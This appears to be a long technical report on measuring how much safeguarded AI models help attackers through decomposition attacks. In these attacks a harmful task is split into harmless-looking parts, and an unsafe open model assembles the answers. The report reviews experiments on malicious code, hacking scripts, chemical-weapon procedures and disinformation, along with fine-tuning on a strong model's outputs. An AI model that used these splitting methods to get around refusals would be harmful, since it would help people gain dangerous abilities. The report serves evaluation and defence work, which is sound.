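OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release it. It had rated o3 below its "High" risk level in biology, but was already treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High". The best model on public sale would have been the right comparison for measuring the lag. Wallace and colleagues also did not retrain the other open models in the study, so they cannot say which one would make the most dangerous W. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple. All the models are now more than a year old, so the scores are out of date, but evaluators can still use the design.

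### Filtered data and tamper-resistant training

Developers have two ways to make an open model less useful to an attacker who tries to make it unsafe. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that a model altered to comply with harmful requests has not learned what it needs to answer them. They can also try to train the model so that later retraining fails or ruins it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) claims that filtering the training data builds safeguards that resist tampering.

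The evidence from gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and did the same to o4-mini, a proprietary model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. The two then did about equally well in biology. The researchers concluded that the cut was not an easy way to make the model safer, but also that an attacker might gain little by putting the material back, which they did not test. The comparison covers only the halving, and removing nearly all the relevant material might give a different result.

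Even strict filtering has a weakness when the attacker has two models, because the safeguarded model may supply the missing knowledge in harmless pieces. Suppose, with invented figures, that filtering reduces the tasks W can do alone from 30 in 100 to 10, and the tasks W and S can do together from 50 to 40. The absolute risk falls by 10 percentage points, but the uplift from S rises from 20 to 30, so the proprietary model looks more dangerous even though the filtering worked. Filtering also suits biology, where specialist knowledge is often the obstacle, better than it suits cyberattacks, which rely on programming skills that developers want their models to have.

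Tamper-resistant training is at an earlier stage. Brown and colleagues cite two attempts, published in 2024 and 2025, and call the problem difficult. Wallace and colleagues expected developers to need new methods of this kind to keep open models safe to release. In July 2026, AISI judged that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Anyone who claims that a model resists tampering should state how much effort the model withstood. Resistance to an amateur with one rented processor is little evidence that a model would resist an attacker with the budget that OpenAI imagined.

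A single resistant model would not be enough, because the attacker can choose any open model ever published, including old ones that nobody can withdraw. In a decomposition attack, W's share is often the easy part, and an old model may be good enough for it. The second premise is therefore hard to make false once it is true for a task, whereas the first can become false with the next release.

### How to run the check

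The evaluator begins with the attacker profile and lists the models that this attacker could obtain on the day of the test. The check then has three steps:

1. Take the open models the attacker could run and, under controlled conditions, alter them as far as the attacker's skill and budget allow. Record how often each still refuses, and compare its scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty before and after.
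2. Give the same unpublished harmful tasks to the best altered model, to the public version of the proprietary model and to its helpful-only version. Use the same tools throughout, and compare the models once at equal numbers of attempts and once at equal cost.
3. Calculate the difference between the helpful-only version, written H, and the open model: D = p(H) − p(W), where p is the success rate.

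H belongs in the formula because it is the upper limit on the ability the safeguarded model could contribute. If W does as well as H, splitting the task can't supply any ability that W lacks, although S may still be faster or have better tools. Outside evaluators rarely have access to H, but they can ask the provider to switch off the system-level safeguards, as CAISI did, or compare the models on harmless tasks that need the same skills.

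The evaluator should decide in advance how small a gap would no longer matter, for example 10 percentage points. If the whole 95 percent confidence interval for D lies below that margin, the test rejects the first premise for this task. If the whole interval lies above it, the premise holds. Otherwise the result is undecided, which is likely with a small test. When both models succeed about 70 percent of the time, and the evaluator treats their results as independent, the interval is roughly:

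D ± 1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The margin of error is about 18 points with 50 tasks and about 6 with 400. A 50-task test could therefore easily miss a real gap of 10 points, so failing to find a difference is not enough to reject the premise that the proprietary model is stronger.

One open model that complies and can do W's share of the work is enough to confirm the second premise. To reject it, the evaluator would have to show that every open model capable of that share either still refuses after the attacker's best efforts or loses the ability to do it. A developer who tests only its own model can't show this.

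Several kinds of event should trigger a new check:

| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A developer publishes an open model that may lead on the task | W's refusals and success rate |
| Somebody publishes an altered or specially trained version of an open model | W's refusals and success rate |
| A provider releases a stronger model, or opens a restricted one to the public | The success rates of H and of the public version |
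| A provider changes its filters or identity checks | The public version's refusals and success rate |
| Running large models becomes much cheaper | Which open models the attacker can run |

The release of GLM-5.3 shows how little time evaluators may have to check a model before its weights are public. Z.ai announced it in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and delayed the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The company tested the model with vetted security partners during the delay, then published the weights. An evaluator with early access and a finished test set could finish a check in two weeks, but one who still had to write the questions probably could not.

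The lag also limits how long a result stays valid. If open models trail proprietary ones by four months on a task, attackers can expect to have an open model as capable as the tested proprietary model about four months after the test. The evaluator should repeat the test at least that often, even if none of the listed events has occurred.

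## Testing whether a harmful task splits into harmless parts

An attacker with a strong safeguarded model and an open model that answers anything can still fail if the task does not split the right way. Every part that is too hard for the open model must look harmless enough for the safeguarded model to answer. This premise is easier to overlook than the two about the models, because researchers have mostly tested decomposition on tasks they expected to split well.

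Each step of a task falls into one of four groups:

| | Looks harmless alone | Looks harmful alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Either model does it | The open model does it |
| Hard | The safeguarded model does it | Neither model does it |

One essential step that is both hard and openly harmful stops the attack unless the attacker finds a way around it. Evaluators have to sort the steps again when either model changes, because a better open model makes more steps easy and a stricter filter on the safeguarded model flags more steps as harmful.

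### A task with six steps

Some invented figures show how much depends on the hard steps. Suppose that the open model completes each of four easy steps 95 percent of the time and each of two hard steps 30 percent of the time. If the attack needs all six steps, and success on one does not affect the others, the open model alone succeeds in about 7 percent of attempts:

0.95⁴ × 0.30² = 0.073

Now suppose that the safeguarded model answers half of the hard steps, and that its answers raise the success rate on those steps to 90 percent. The average hard step then succeeds 60 percent of the time (half of 90 plus half of 30), and the whole attack succeeds in about 29 percent of attempts:

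0.95⁴ × 0.60² = 0.293

The uplift is 22 percentage points, even though the safeguarded model refused half of the hard steps, where the attacker needed it most. If it had answered all of them, the attack would have succeeded 66 percent of the time.

The 29 percent figure assumes that refusals occur at random. If every task has one hard step that the safeguarded model always answers and one that it always refuses, the attack succeeds 22 percent of the time. If the model answers both hard steps in half of the tasks and neither in the rest, the success rate is 37 percent. The model refuses half of the hard steps in all three cases, so an evaluator needs to record which refusals occur in the same task.

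The attacker's ability to check the work also matters. Suppose they can tell when a step has failed and can try each step five times, with independent results, while the safeguarded model keeps refusing the same steps. The open model alone then succeeds 69 percent of the time, and the pair succeeds 84 percent of the time. Retrying greatly raises the absolute risk but lowers the uplift to 15 points. It is far easier in programming than in laboratory work.

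### Four experiments from 2024

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in April and May 2024. The models they used are now outdated, but their controls are still worth copying. In one control, each weak model tried the whole task at once. In the other, it worked through the same split without help from another model. Without the second control, a tester could credit the safeguarded model with a gain that came from splitting alone.

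The flawed-code experiment used 100 programming questions, each with three possible security flaws, for 300 tasks. The safeguarded model wrote a sound program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the open model then added the flaw. In the image experiment, the attacker wanted realistic nude images of people in 300 described scenes. DALL-E 3 (2023) generated each scene with the people clothed, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) then altered the image.

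A person chose how to split the task in both of those experiments. In the other two, the open model chose three related harmless tasks and used the safeguarded model's solutions as examples. The goal in one of these was to produce 130 working hacking scripts. The goal in the other was to write tweets that would make particular users think worse of a politician. GPT-4 simulated those users, based on tweet histories from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation operation.

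The table gives success rates in percent. The last column subtracts the better of the two results without the safeguarded model.

| Task | Open model | Safeguarded model | Open model, one go | Open model, split | Both models | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 | 39.4 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 | 25.4 |
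| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 | 6.0 |
| Images, ordinary scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Images, unrealistic scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| Images, yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
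| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 | 10.7 |
| Tweets, one user | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 | 3.7 |
| Tweets, two users | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 8.4 |

None of the safeguarded models in the table exceeded 1.5 percent alone, and Claude 3 Opus nearly always refused. Pairing helped in every row, but by very different amounts.

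In the flawed-code experiment, the combination of Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus fits the premise almost perfectly, because Llama could make the malicious edit but could not write the program. Mixtral gained much less, rising from 25 to 31 percent, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. Even when given a sound program, Mixtral failed more than two-thirds of the time, so the harmful part was apparently not easy for it. Llama 2 13B did worse still, refusing about 84 percent of the requests to add a flaw to Opus's code, and the pair succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

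The tweet results show why the second control is needed. For a single user, the success rate rose from 47 to 72 percent, but Mistral 7B reached 68 percent by splitting the task and doing all the parts itself. Claude 3 Opus therefore added fewer than four points, about one standard error. It added more on the harder task of making the same tweets work on two users at once.

Splitting a task can hurt a model working alone. It lowered the success of both Mistral 7B and Mixtral on flawed code and hacking scripts. Another version of the paper by Brown and colleagues, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), reports that splitting also hurts performance when the strong model would have answered the whole question. The attacker accepts that loss to get answers the strong model would otherwise refuse to give.

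The experiments have several limits. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models under test, wrote the programming questions, the flaws and the hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues concede that such questions vary slightly less than human-written ones would. GPT-4 judged everything except the images, which the researchers labelled by hand without knowing how each had been made. GPT-4 read the code but did not run it, so its verdict that code "works out of the box" was untested. The researchers say that hiring experts to label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and that a jump from 3 to 43 percent is too large to be an artefact of the judge. The second argument is persuasive for Llama 2 70B, but the six-point difference for Mixtral could still be an artefact. The voters were simulated, so the experiments did not test whether the tweets would persuade real people.

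The researchers also chose the four tasks because they expected them to split. The results prove that such tasks exist but don't show how common they are.

### Newer models with tools

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested the premise on agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a computer. Their benchmark has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a messaging system. The tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. To qualify, a task had to meet four conditions:

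- The whole task is harmful.
- It needs several steps that depend on one another.
- Each step is harmless alone, and together the steps complete the harmful task.
- A weak unsafe model cannot do the whole task.

The researchers checked the last condition with an altered Llama 3.1 8B (2024), which refused nothing and completed none of the 253 tasks.

Seven agents then received each task whole and in parts. Six each used a different model: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 from 2026. These six refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks but only 6 to 17 percent of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised their success rates from at most 2.8 percent to between 43 and 68 percent. The seventh agent, which used Qwen3-Coder-30B (2025), refused only 24 percent of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16 to 32 percent when they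 were split.

The steps looked harmless to current models as well as to those of 2024, but this took deliberate work. The researchers had built the tasks from neutral actions, but filling in specific records and values turned many steps into instructions that a filter would readily refuse. They had another model rewrite the steps before the test, and three safety classifiers then rated about 97 percent of them as harmless. An attacker would still risk a refusal over a long task. If each of six steps had an independent 3 percent chance of being refused, about 17 percent of tasks would meet at least one refusal.

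Most failures on split tasks came from errors in carrying them out, and refusals accounted for 3 to 32 percent, depending on the agent. Kothamasu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the number of steps and the success rate, although the six-step arithmetic implies that more steps should mean more failures. This may be because a finer split produces easier steps. Evaluators should therefore measure success on the whole task and use multiplication only as a rough guide.

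This benchmark can't measure the uplift for a two-model attacker, because one agent carried out every step of a task and nobody ran the weak model on the split version. That run would have been equivalent to the second control in the 2024 experiments. GLM-5.3 also has open weights, so an attacker who altered it to comply might not need a safeguarded model or a split. The researchers built every task to be splittable, so the high success rates apply only to splittable tasks.

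### Harmless neighbours of a hard step

A hard, harmful step doesn't always stop the attacker, because a safeguarded model may provide harmless examples that teach the open model the skill that step requires. The hacking-script attack already worked this way, since Claude 3 Opus wrote no part of the final script. An elicitation attack goes further by training the open model on thousands of such examples. The attacker then needs only harmless work similar enough to the hard step to help, even if the step itself looks harmful.

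Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how far this help goes on eight tasks about chemical weapons, including production, purification and safe handling. Anthropic had used the same tasks to test its own safeguards. The result is a share called the performance gap recovered (PGR). W and W′ are again the open model before and after training, H is the strong model without its refusals, and m is the average score on a task:

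PGR = [m(W′) − m(W)] / [m(H) − m(W)]

If W scores 1, H scores 3 and the trained model scores 1.8, the training recovered 40 percent of the gap. The 38.8 percent for Llama 3.3 70B is an average over the eight tasks, with the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for H. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, recovered 24.7 percent.

PGR is a share of a gap in quality scores, so a value of 39 percent does not mean that 39 percent of the procedures would work. It is a poor indicator of danger unless the evaluator also reports the size of the gap and the quality of H's answers. The ratio is unstable when the two models score nearly the same, because a small error in the denominator changes it greatly.

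To test whether the gain came from the strong model, the researchers trained the same open models on two other sets of material. In one, the open model wrote both the questions and the answers. The other was free chemistry textbooks at school and undergraduate level, which contained about 14 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 9.7 million in Claude's answers. Neither set helped much, and some results were negative. For Llama 3.3 70B, the textbooks gave −4.6 percent. Rewriting them as questions and answers, in case the format was the problem, gave −1.7 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

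These baselines make it unlikely that the training procedure alone produced the gain. They are less convincing as a test of what public information can do, because an attacker could find more advanced material than an undergraduate textbook. The uplift might be smaller against a baseline that used such material.

Training also helped less when its subject was less closely related to the harmful tasks. In a separate comparison of subjects, harmless questions from the closest branch of chemistry recovered 33.7 percent of the gap, while a more distant branch recovered 11.2 percent. Biology recovered 16.9 percent, but that figure is misleadingly high because one of the eight tasks was mainly about a biological weapon. All the training answers had a similar style and length, so the differences suggest that the open model learned some chemistry and did not just copy the strong model's style. Defenders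 might therefore be able to remove most of the benefit to attackers by restricting a narrow subject.

The same study gives a rough estimate of how much the safeguards contributed to the gap between the open model and the strong one. When the researchers trained Llama on openly harmful answers from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaving out the chemicals in the test, it recovered 50.9 percent of the gap. With harmless answers collected in the same way, it recovered 33.7 percent. The safeguards therefore reduced the attacker's gain by about 17 points, or a third. About 49 percent of the gap remained even with harmful training material, so refusals cannot explain that part.

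A stronger teacher more than made up for the safeguards. Training on harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus (2025) recovered 71.1 percent of the same gap, measured against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training also worked better than showing the model examples during the task, as in the hacking experiment. Showing it three examples recovered about 15 percent of the gap, showing it twenty recovered about 18 percent, and adding more did not help. These tests used slightly different settings from the main experiment, however.

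### How far to trust the chemistry scores

All of these percentages depend on a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), that compared each written procedure with reference answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked it against experts in chemical weapons, who compared 120 pairs of answers and said which would be more useful to a novice. The model's choice matched the experts' in 88 percent of pairs. A rubric that counted technical keywords matched in 75 percent, and choosing the longer answer matched in 72 percent.

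The keyword rubric was thus barely better than length alone, and by another measure it was worse. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the strength of the experts' preferences, compared with 0.43 for length and 0.54 for the model's comparisons. By the rubric, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5 percent of the gap instead of 38.8 percent, so an evaluator who had used only keywords would have reported a much more alarming result on weaker evidence.

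The 88 percent agreement between the model and the experts comes from a limited check. The experts saw only four of the eight tasks, all about synthesis. In the check, the model compared two answers directly, whereas in the experiments it compared each answer with reference answers and averaged the differences. The researchers also shortened and reworded the model's instructions after the experts had seen them, though the earlier version agreed with the experts almost as often, at 87 percent. Nobody carried out any of the procedures to test whether they worked.

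### Why harmless parts are hard to withhold

The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues rates how harmful a harmless-looking answer is. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry, keeping only those that a safety classifier flagged. A small model asked a larger one related questions and then answered the original question. They compared this approach with PAIR, an automated jailbreak.

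With Mistral 7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak, and 0.48 on chemistry, compared with 0.32. With natural logarithms, 0.95 is roughly what an attacker gains by going from a one-in-four guess to 80 percent confidence. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, both methods leaked less, but decomposition still leaked more than the jailbreak. Decomposition's advantage was statistically significant in every comparison except Mistral on chemistry. Decomposition also triggered the safety filter less often. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison between methods is more useful now than the leakage values.

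The measure makes it possible to state what a perfect defence would cost. Suppose the provider wants the expected leakage from any one answer to stay below a limit, ε, and that the worst single answer would leak L. One crude defence is to answer at random with probability t and otherwise return nothing:

t = ε / L, or 1 if ε is larger than L

If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the provider answers one request in five, so an honest user who asks the same kind of question receives a fifth of the benefit. Leakage also adds up over a conversation. To keep the total from six unrelated answers below 0.1, the provider would have to lower the limit for each to about 0.017 and answer only one request in thirty.

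No sensible provider would refuse at random, and Glukhov and colleagues use the scheme mainly to show that a guarantee is possible. Their general proof that limiting leakage reduces usefulness also shows that usefulness must fall for people who need nearly the same knowledge as the harmful question requires, though it can stay high for people whose questions have little to do with it. The demonstration system in the chemistry study is an extreme case of this loss. It refused nearly all ordinary chemistry questions and still did not stop the elicitation attack. Training on its answers to other harmless questions recovered 49.0 percent of the gap, compared with 47.2 percent for training on an unguarded model's answers.

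A provider can make a hard step unavailable only by also refusing everyone else who needs the same knowledge. The premise is therefore more likely to hold in subjects like programming, where many honest people need that knowledge and the hard steps will probably stay available. In a narrow subject with few legitimate users, the provider can refuse more freely or ask who the user is.

### Tasks that may resist splitting

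Every experiment so far has produced text, code, an image or a change on a computer. Tasks with other requirements might not split into harmless parts, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

Hands-on skill is the clearest case, because splitting a written procedure does not change the practical work, which neither model can do. If the six-step attack also needed a laboratory step that the attacker completed 20 percent of the time with or without a model, the success rates of 7 and 29 percent would fall to about 1.5 and 6 percent, and the uplift would fall from 22 points to about 4. Scoring only the written plan would still give an uplift of 22 points. Harmless advice on technique might also improve the practical step, but measuring how much would require a trial in which people do the work.

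In some tasks, each action depends on what happened a moment earlier. The steps in Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark depended on one another, but the files and databases stayed as the last step had left them, so an agent with no memory of the earlier steps could continue the work. A live intrusion is harder to split up because defenders may change the network between two requests. The attacker then has to describe the new situation to the safeguarded model each time. A fuller description gets a better answer but also makes the purpose more obvious. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign responded to this problem by lying about who they were.

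Other tasks require one model to consider a large amount of material at once. For instance, a model may have to read distant parts of a program together to find a flaw that arises only from their interaction, and it could miss the flaw if the program were split among several requests. A simpler limit in 2024 was the size of a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Jones and colleagues had to leave Llama 2 out of the hacking experiment because Claude's three solutions did not fit in Llama 2's context. Current models accept far more text, so this limit has mostly gone. It is less clear whether a weaker open model can make good use of a long and complicated set of partial answers.

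An evaluator can measure these losses without giving the safeguarded model anything harmful. The evaluator builds a harmless version of the task, with the same number of steps, the same dependencies between them and similar difficulty, and has the safeguarded model do it both whole and in parts. For an intrusion, the harmless version could be repairing a fault across several connected servers. If the model completes 80 percent of these harmless tasks when given them whole and 50 percent when given them in parts, splitting lowers the completion rate by 30 percentage points before any refusals are counted. The evaluator still needs to test the harmful version, because the harmless one cannot show which steps the safeguarded model would refuse.

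To learn how common splittable tasks are, the evaluator should list the harmful tasks before anyone tries to split them, and keep the ones that don't split well in the total. If 30 of 100 tasks split well, and the safeguarded model adds 40 percentage points of uplift on those and none on the others, the average uplift over the whole list is 12 points. Testing only the splittable tasks would give 40 points.

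## Building the test set and measuring uplift

An uplift figure depends as much on the test tasks as on the models. Brown and colleagues built their fifty biology questions with this in mind, and they describe their work as the first automated evaluation of misuse uplift. Several features of the benchmark could mislead anyone who reads or copies it.

### The uplift formula

Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of harmful tasks, T, as:

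Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with help from the safeguarded model S, and r_weak is the share the unsafe open model W completes alone when asked directly. Both rates must come from the same tasks.

The formula leaves out S's success rate under direct questioning because an attacker who holds W can already get the score W gets alone. On Brown and colleagues' questions, GPT-5 got 1.3 percent right when asked directly, and the decomposition attack got 50.6 percent. The paper describes gains of this kind as a lift of "nearly 50%", but Qwen2.5-7B, the weak model in the experiment, gets about 25 percent by guessing, so the uplift is roughly 26 percentage points.

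Each rate should also be the best the attacker could achieve under the threat model. For r_attack, this means trying several strategies and taking the most successful. For r_weak, it means letting W do more than answer directly, such as splitting the questions and answering the parts itself. Qwen2.5-7B reached roughly 30 percent this way, and the uplift from GPT-5 over that baseline is about 20 points.

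### Three conditions for a test item

Brown and colleagues include an item only if the weak open model fails it, the safeguarded model refuses it, and a helpful-only model can answer it.

Without the first condition, the test has little room to show uplift. If W completes 80 of 100 tasks alone, the uplift cannot exceed 20 points. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has this problem. Brown and colleagues ran its chemical, biological and cybercrime sections on a range of models with a simple jailbreak. Most models scored above 80 percent, including relatively weak ones.

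If S does not refuse the items, the attacker can just ask it, so the test can show only that one model is more capable than another, not whether a safeguard works. Brown and colleagues found this problem in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for making weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of its questions without refusing. Kothamasu and colleagues report a milder version in tests of agents, where three agents refused 11 to 29 percent of the tasks in one earlier benchmark and 20 to 55 percent in another.

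The third condition guards against impossible or badly written items. If 20 of 50 questions have no correct option, an attacker can score above 60 percent only by lucky guesses at the answer key, and S looks less useful than it is. Kothamasu and colleagues did not include this condition among their four. They checked every task by hand, but without a run by a capable model that refuses nothing, it is hard to tell how many of the tasks the agents failed were feasible.

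The first two conditions are difficult to satisfy together because hard questions are often harmless and harmful ones are often easy. Brown and colleagues also tried starting from difficult mathematics questions and from standard jailbreak requests, but neither produced a question that was both hard enough and consistently refused.

All three conditions depend on which models are used and when. When Brown and colleagues replaced their weak model with the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same procedure produced 126 easier questions. On those, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) could serve as the strong model, scoring 40 percent when asked directly and 84 percent through decomposition. A question that meets the conditions for one pair of models may therefore be useless for another.

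### From thousands of candidates to fifty questions

Brown and colleagues began with WMDP questions and asked GPT-4.1 (2025) to rewrite them as more harmful ones on the same topics. GPT-4.1 complied, which is a safety finding in itself. The other stages were filters:

| Stage | Models used | Rule | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | GPT-4.1 | Make the question harmful and keep the topic | 4,800 |
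| Answerability | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 | All must choose the same answer | 4,042 |
| Harmfulness | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | The model must refuse | 1,227 |
| Difficulty | Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B | Wrong in at least four of five runs | 50 |

These counts come from the main text. The appendix instead describes three rounds of 3,000, 2,000 and 2,500 candidates, or 7,500 in total, which produced 15, 26 and 16 acceptable questions. Brown and colleagues then removed the seven most similar, which again leaves 50. They do not explain the difference between 4,800 and 7,500. It does not affect the results, but the larger total lowers the yield from about 1 percent to about 0.7 percent, which matters to anyone planning to build a similar set. The second round, for which the researchers requested questions on ten topics missing from the first, had the best yield, at 1.3 percent.

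The difficulty filter removed 96 percent of the questions that had passed the other filters. Small open models could therefore answer most of the questions Claude refused, getting them right in at least two of five runs. The published uplift covers only the hardest 4 percent. If S added 26 points on those fifty questions and nothing on the rest, the average uplift over all 1,227 refused questions would be about one point.

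*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that if a test contains only items that one model solves and another fails, the first model's apparent superiority is misleading, because the selection guaranteed it. Brown and colleagues select tasks this way deliberately, because they want tasks on which uplift is possible. Their set is well suited to comparing attacks or defences, but it cannot measure how much a safeguarded model adds on a typical harmful task.

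They also checked whether the questions measure biological ability. They tested ten models that rarely refuse on three other sets of biology questions and combined the results into one score per model. Scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this combined score, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. The 0.94 is convincing even with only ten models, but the 0.11 is very uncertain, since a true correlation as high as 0.6 could easily produce it.

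### What the benchmark found

The table shows the percentage of the fifty questions answered correctly. The last column subtracts 25 percent, the approximate score of Qwen2.5-7B, from the result with the trained splitting model.

| Safeguarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter | Approximate uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 21 |
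| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 56 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 26 |

Decomposition made the greatest difference with GPT-5, where the best jailbreak reached only 18.7 percent, but GPT-5 gave the attacker one of the smallest uplifts in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini gave the largest, mainly because they answered most of the questions when asked directly. Ranking the models only by how much decomposition improves on a direct question would therefore make GPT-5 look like the most dangerous of them.

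GPT-5's safeguards also blocked many of the sub-questions. The model answered 48.3 percent of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent. Brown and colleagues found that the attack's success increased with the share of sub-questions answered. A provider that tightened its filters might therefore reduce the uplift further, but its model would be less useful to people who ask similar questions for good reasons.

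A score of 50.6 percent overstates what the attacker learned, because some of the correct answers were guesses. If the attacker either knows an answer or picks at random among four options, the share actually known is:

(0.506 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.34

The pair therefore answered about a third of the questions correctly without guessing. A real attacker has no list of options to choose from, which makes the task harder still.

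Here too, splitting a question lowers the score when the safeguarded model would have answered it directly. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreak beat the best decomposition attack by almost seven points. GPT-4.1 also did better on the WMDP questions when asked directly. Brown and colleagues conclude that decomposition's gains come from the strong model's answers, not from extra computation.

The table also shows that refusals by one company's models do not predict refusals by another's. Claude was used to help select the questions, yet o3-mini answered 78 percent of them correctly, so the second condition did not hold for o3-mini. The two Claude models' direct scores are low partly because of this selection. GPT-5 was not used in the selection, so its direct score of 1.3 percent is better evidence of effective refusal.

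Brown and colleagues also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. Decomposition raised the success rate on these too, but by less than in biology, which they attribute partly to the models' willingness to answer cybersecurity questions directly. With 15 questions, one answer changes the score by almost seven percentage points, so the result is evidence of little more than the direction of the effect.

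### Stronger open models

Qwen2.5-7B was a weak choice for W even in 2025. Brown and colleagues repeated the biology test with four larger open models, splitting each question into six parts. The table gives scores in percent and uplift in percentage points.

| Open model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 34 | 71 | 37 | 81 | 47 |
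| Kimi K2 (2025) | 50 | 76 | 26 | 83 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 68 | 78 | 10 | 88 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B (2025) | 73 | 73 | 0 | 85 | 12 |

Kimi K2's unaided score is its score with Gemini 2.5 minus the reported uplift of 33 points. Its uplift from GPT-5 is its score with GPT-5 minus that unaided score.

The four open models score within seven points of one another when paired with GPT-5, but their baseline scores, measured alone, span 39 points. The differences in uplift therefore come almost entirely from the baselines. Two of the baselines are too low because Kimi K2 and Llama refused some of the questions. As tested, neither model fits the definition of an unsafe open model.

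The correction could be large. If an altered Llama 3.1 405B that refused nothing scored 68 percent, as Qwen2.5-72B did, its uplift from GPT-5 would be 3 points instead of 37, even though GPT-5 contributed the same answers. Some of the 37 points may not come from GPT-5's knowledge. Llama had to read the harmful question again to assemble the final answer, and this time it got 71 percent right, perhaps because it refused less often when the question came with a set of partial answers. An evaluator could check this by giving Llama its own partial answers instead of GPT-5's. Brown and colleagues report such a control only for Qwen2.5-7B.

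An attacker can also choose among open models, and the best one alone may not be the best in a pair. Qwen3-235B scored highest alone, at 73 percent. The best pair with GPT-5 used Qwen2.5-72B and scored 78 percent, so an attacker who could run all four open models would gain about 5 points from GPT-5. The best pair with Gemini 2.5 scored 88 percent, a gain of 15 points. These gains are better estimates of how much the safeguarded models added than any single row, although the highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

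The pairs might have done better with more effort, since Brown and colleagues spent less time adjusting the attack for these models and did not use the trained splitter. The zero for Qwen3-235B comes from one fairly simple attack, and a near-zero uplift does not by itself show that the safeguarded model is harmless.

### When models write the answer key

Brown and colleagues counted an answer to these questions as correct if DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose it; no expert set the answers. They call this agreement a proxy for correctness, and it is less reliable the more often models make the same mistakes.

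Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined a simpler kind of agreement, a model's agreement with itself. Participants in a graduate course gave several models difficult four-option science questions, asking each question fifty times. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Agreement among three different models should be stronger evidence, but the models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. The overlap was greater between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

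When nearly all models agree on an answer, that answer can be more reliable than the official key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But such cases were rare in a set of over 12,000 questions, and agreement among only three models is weaker evidence.

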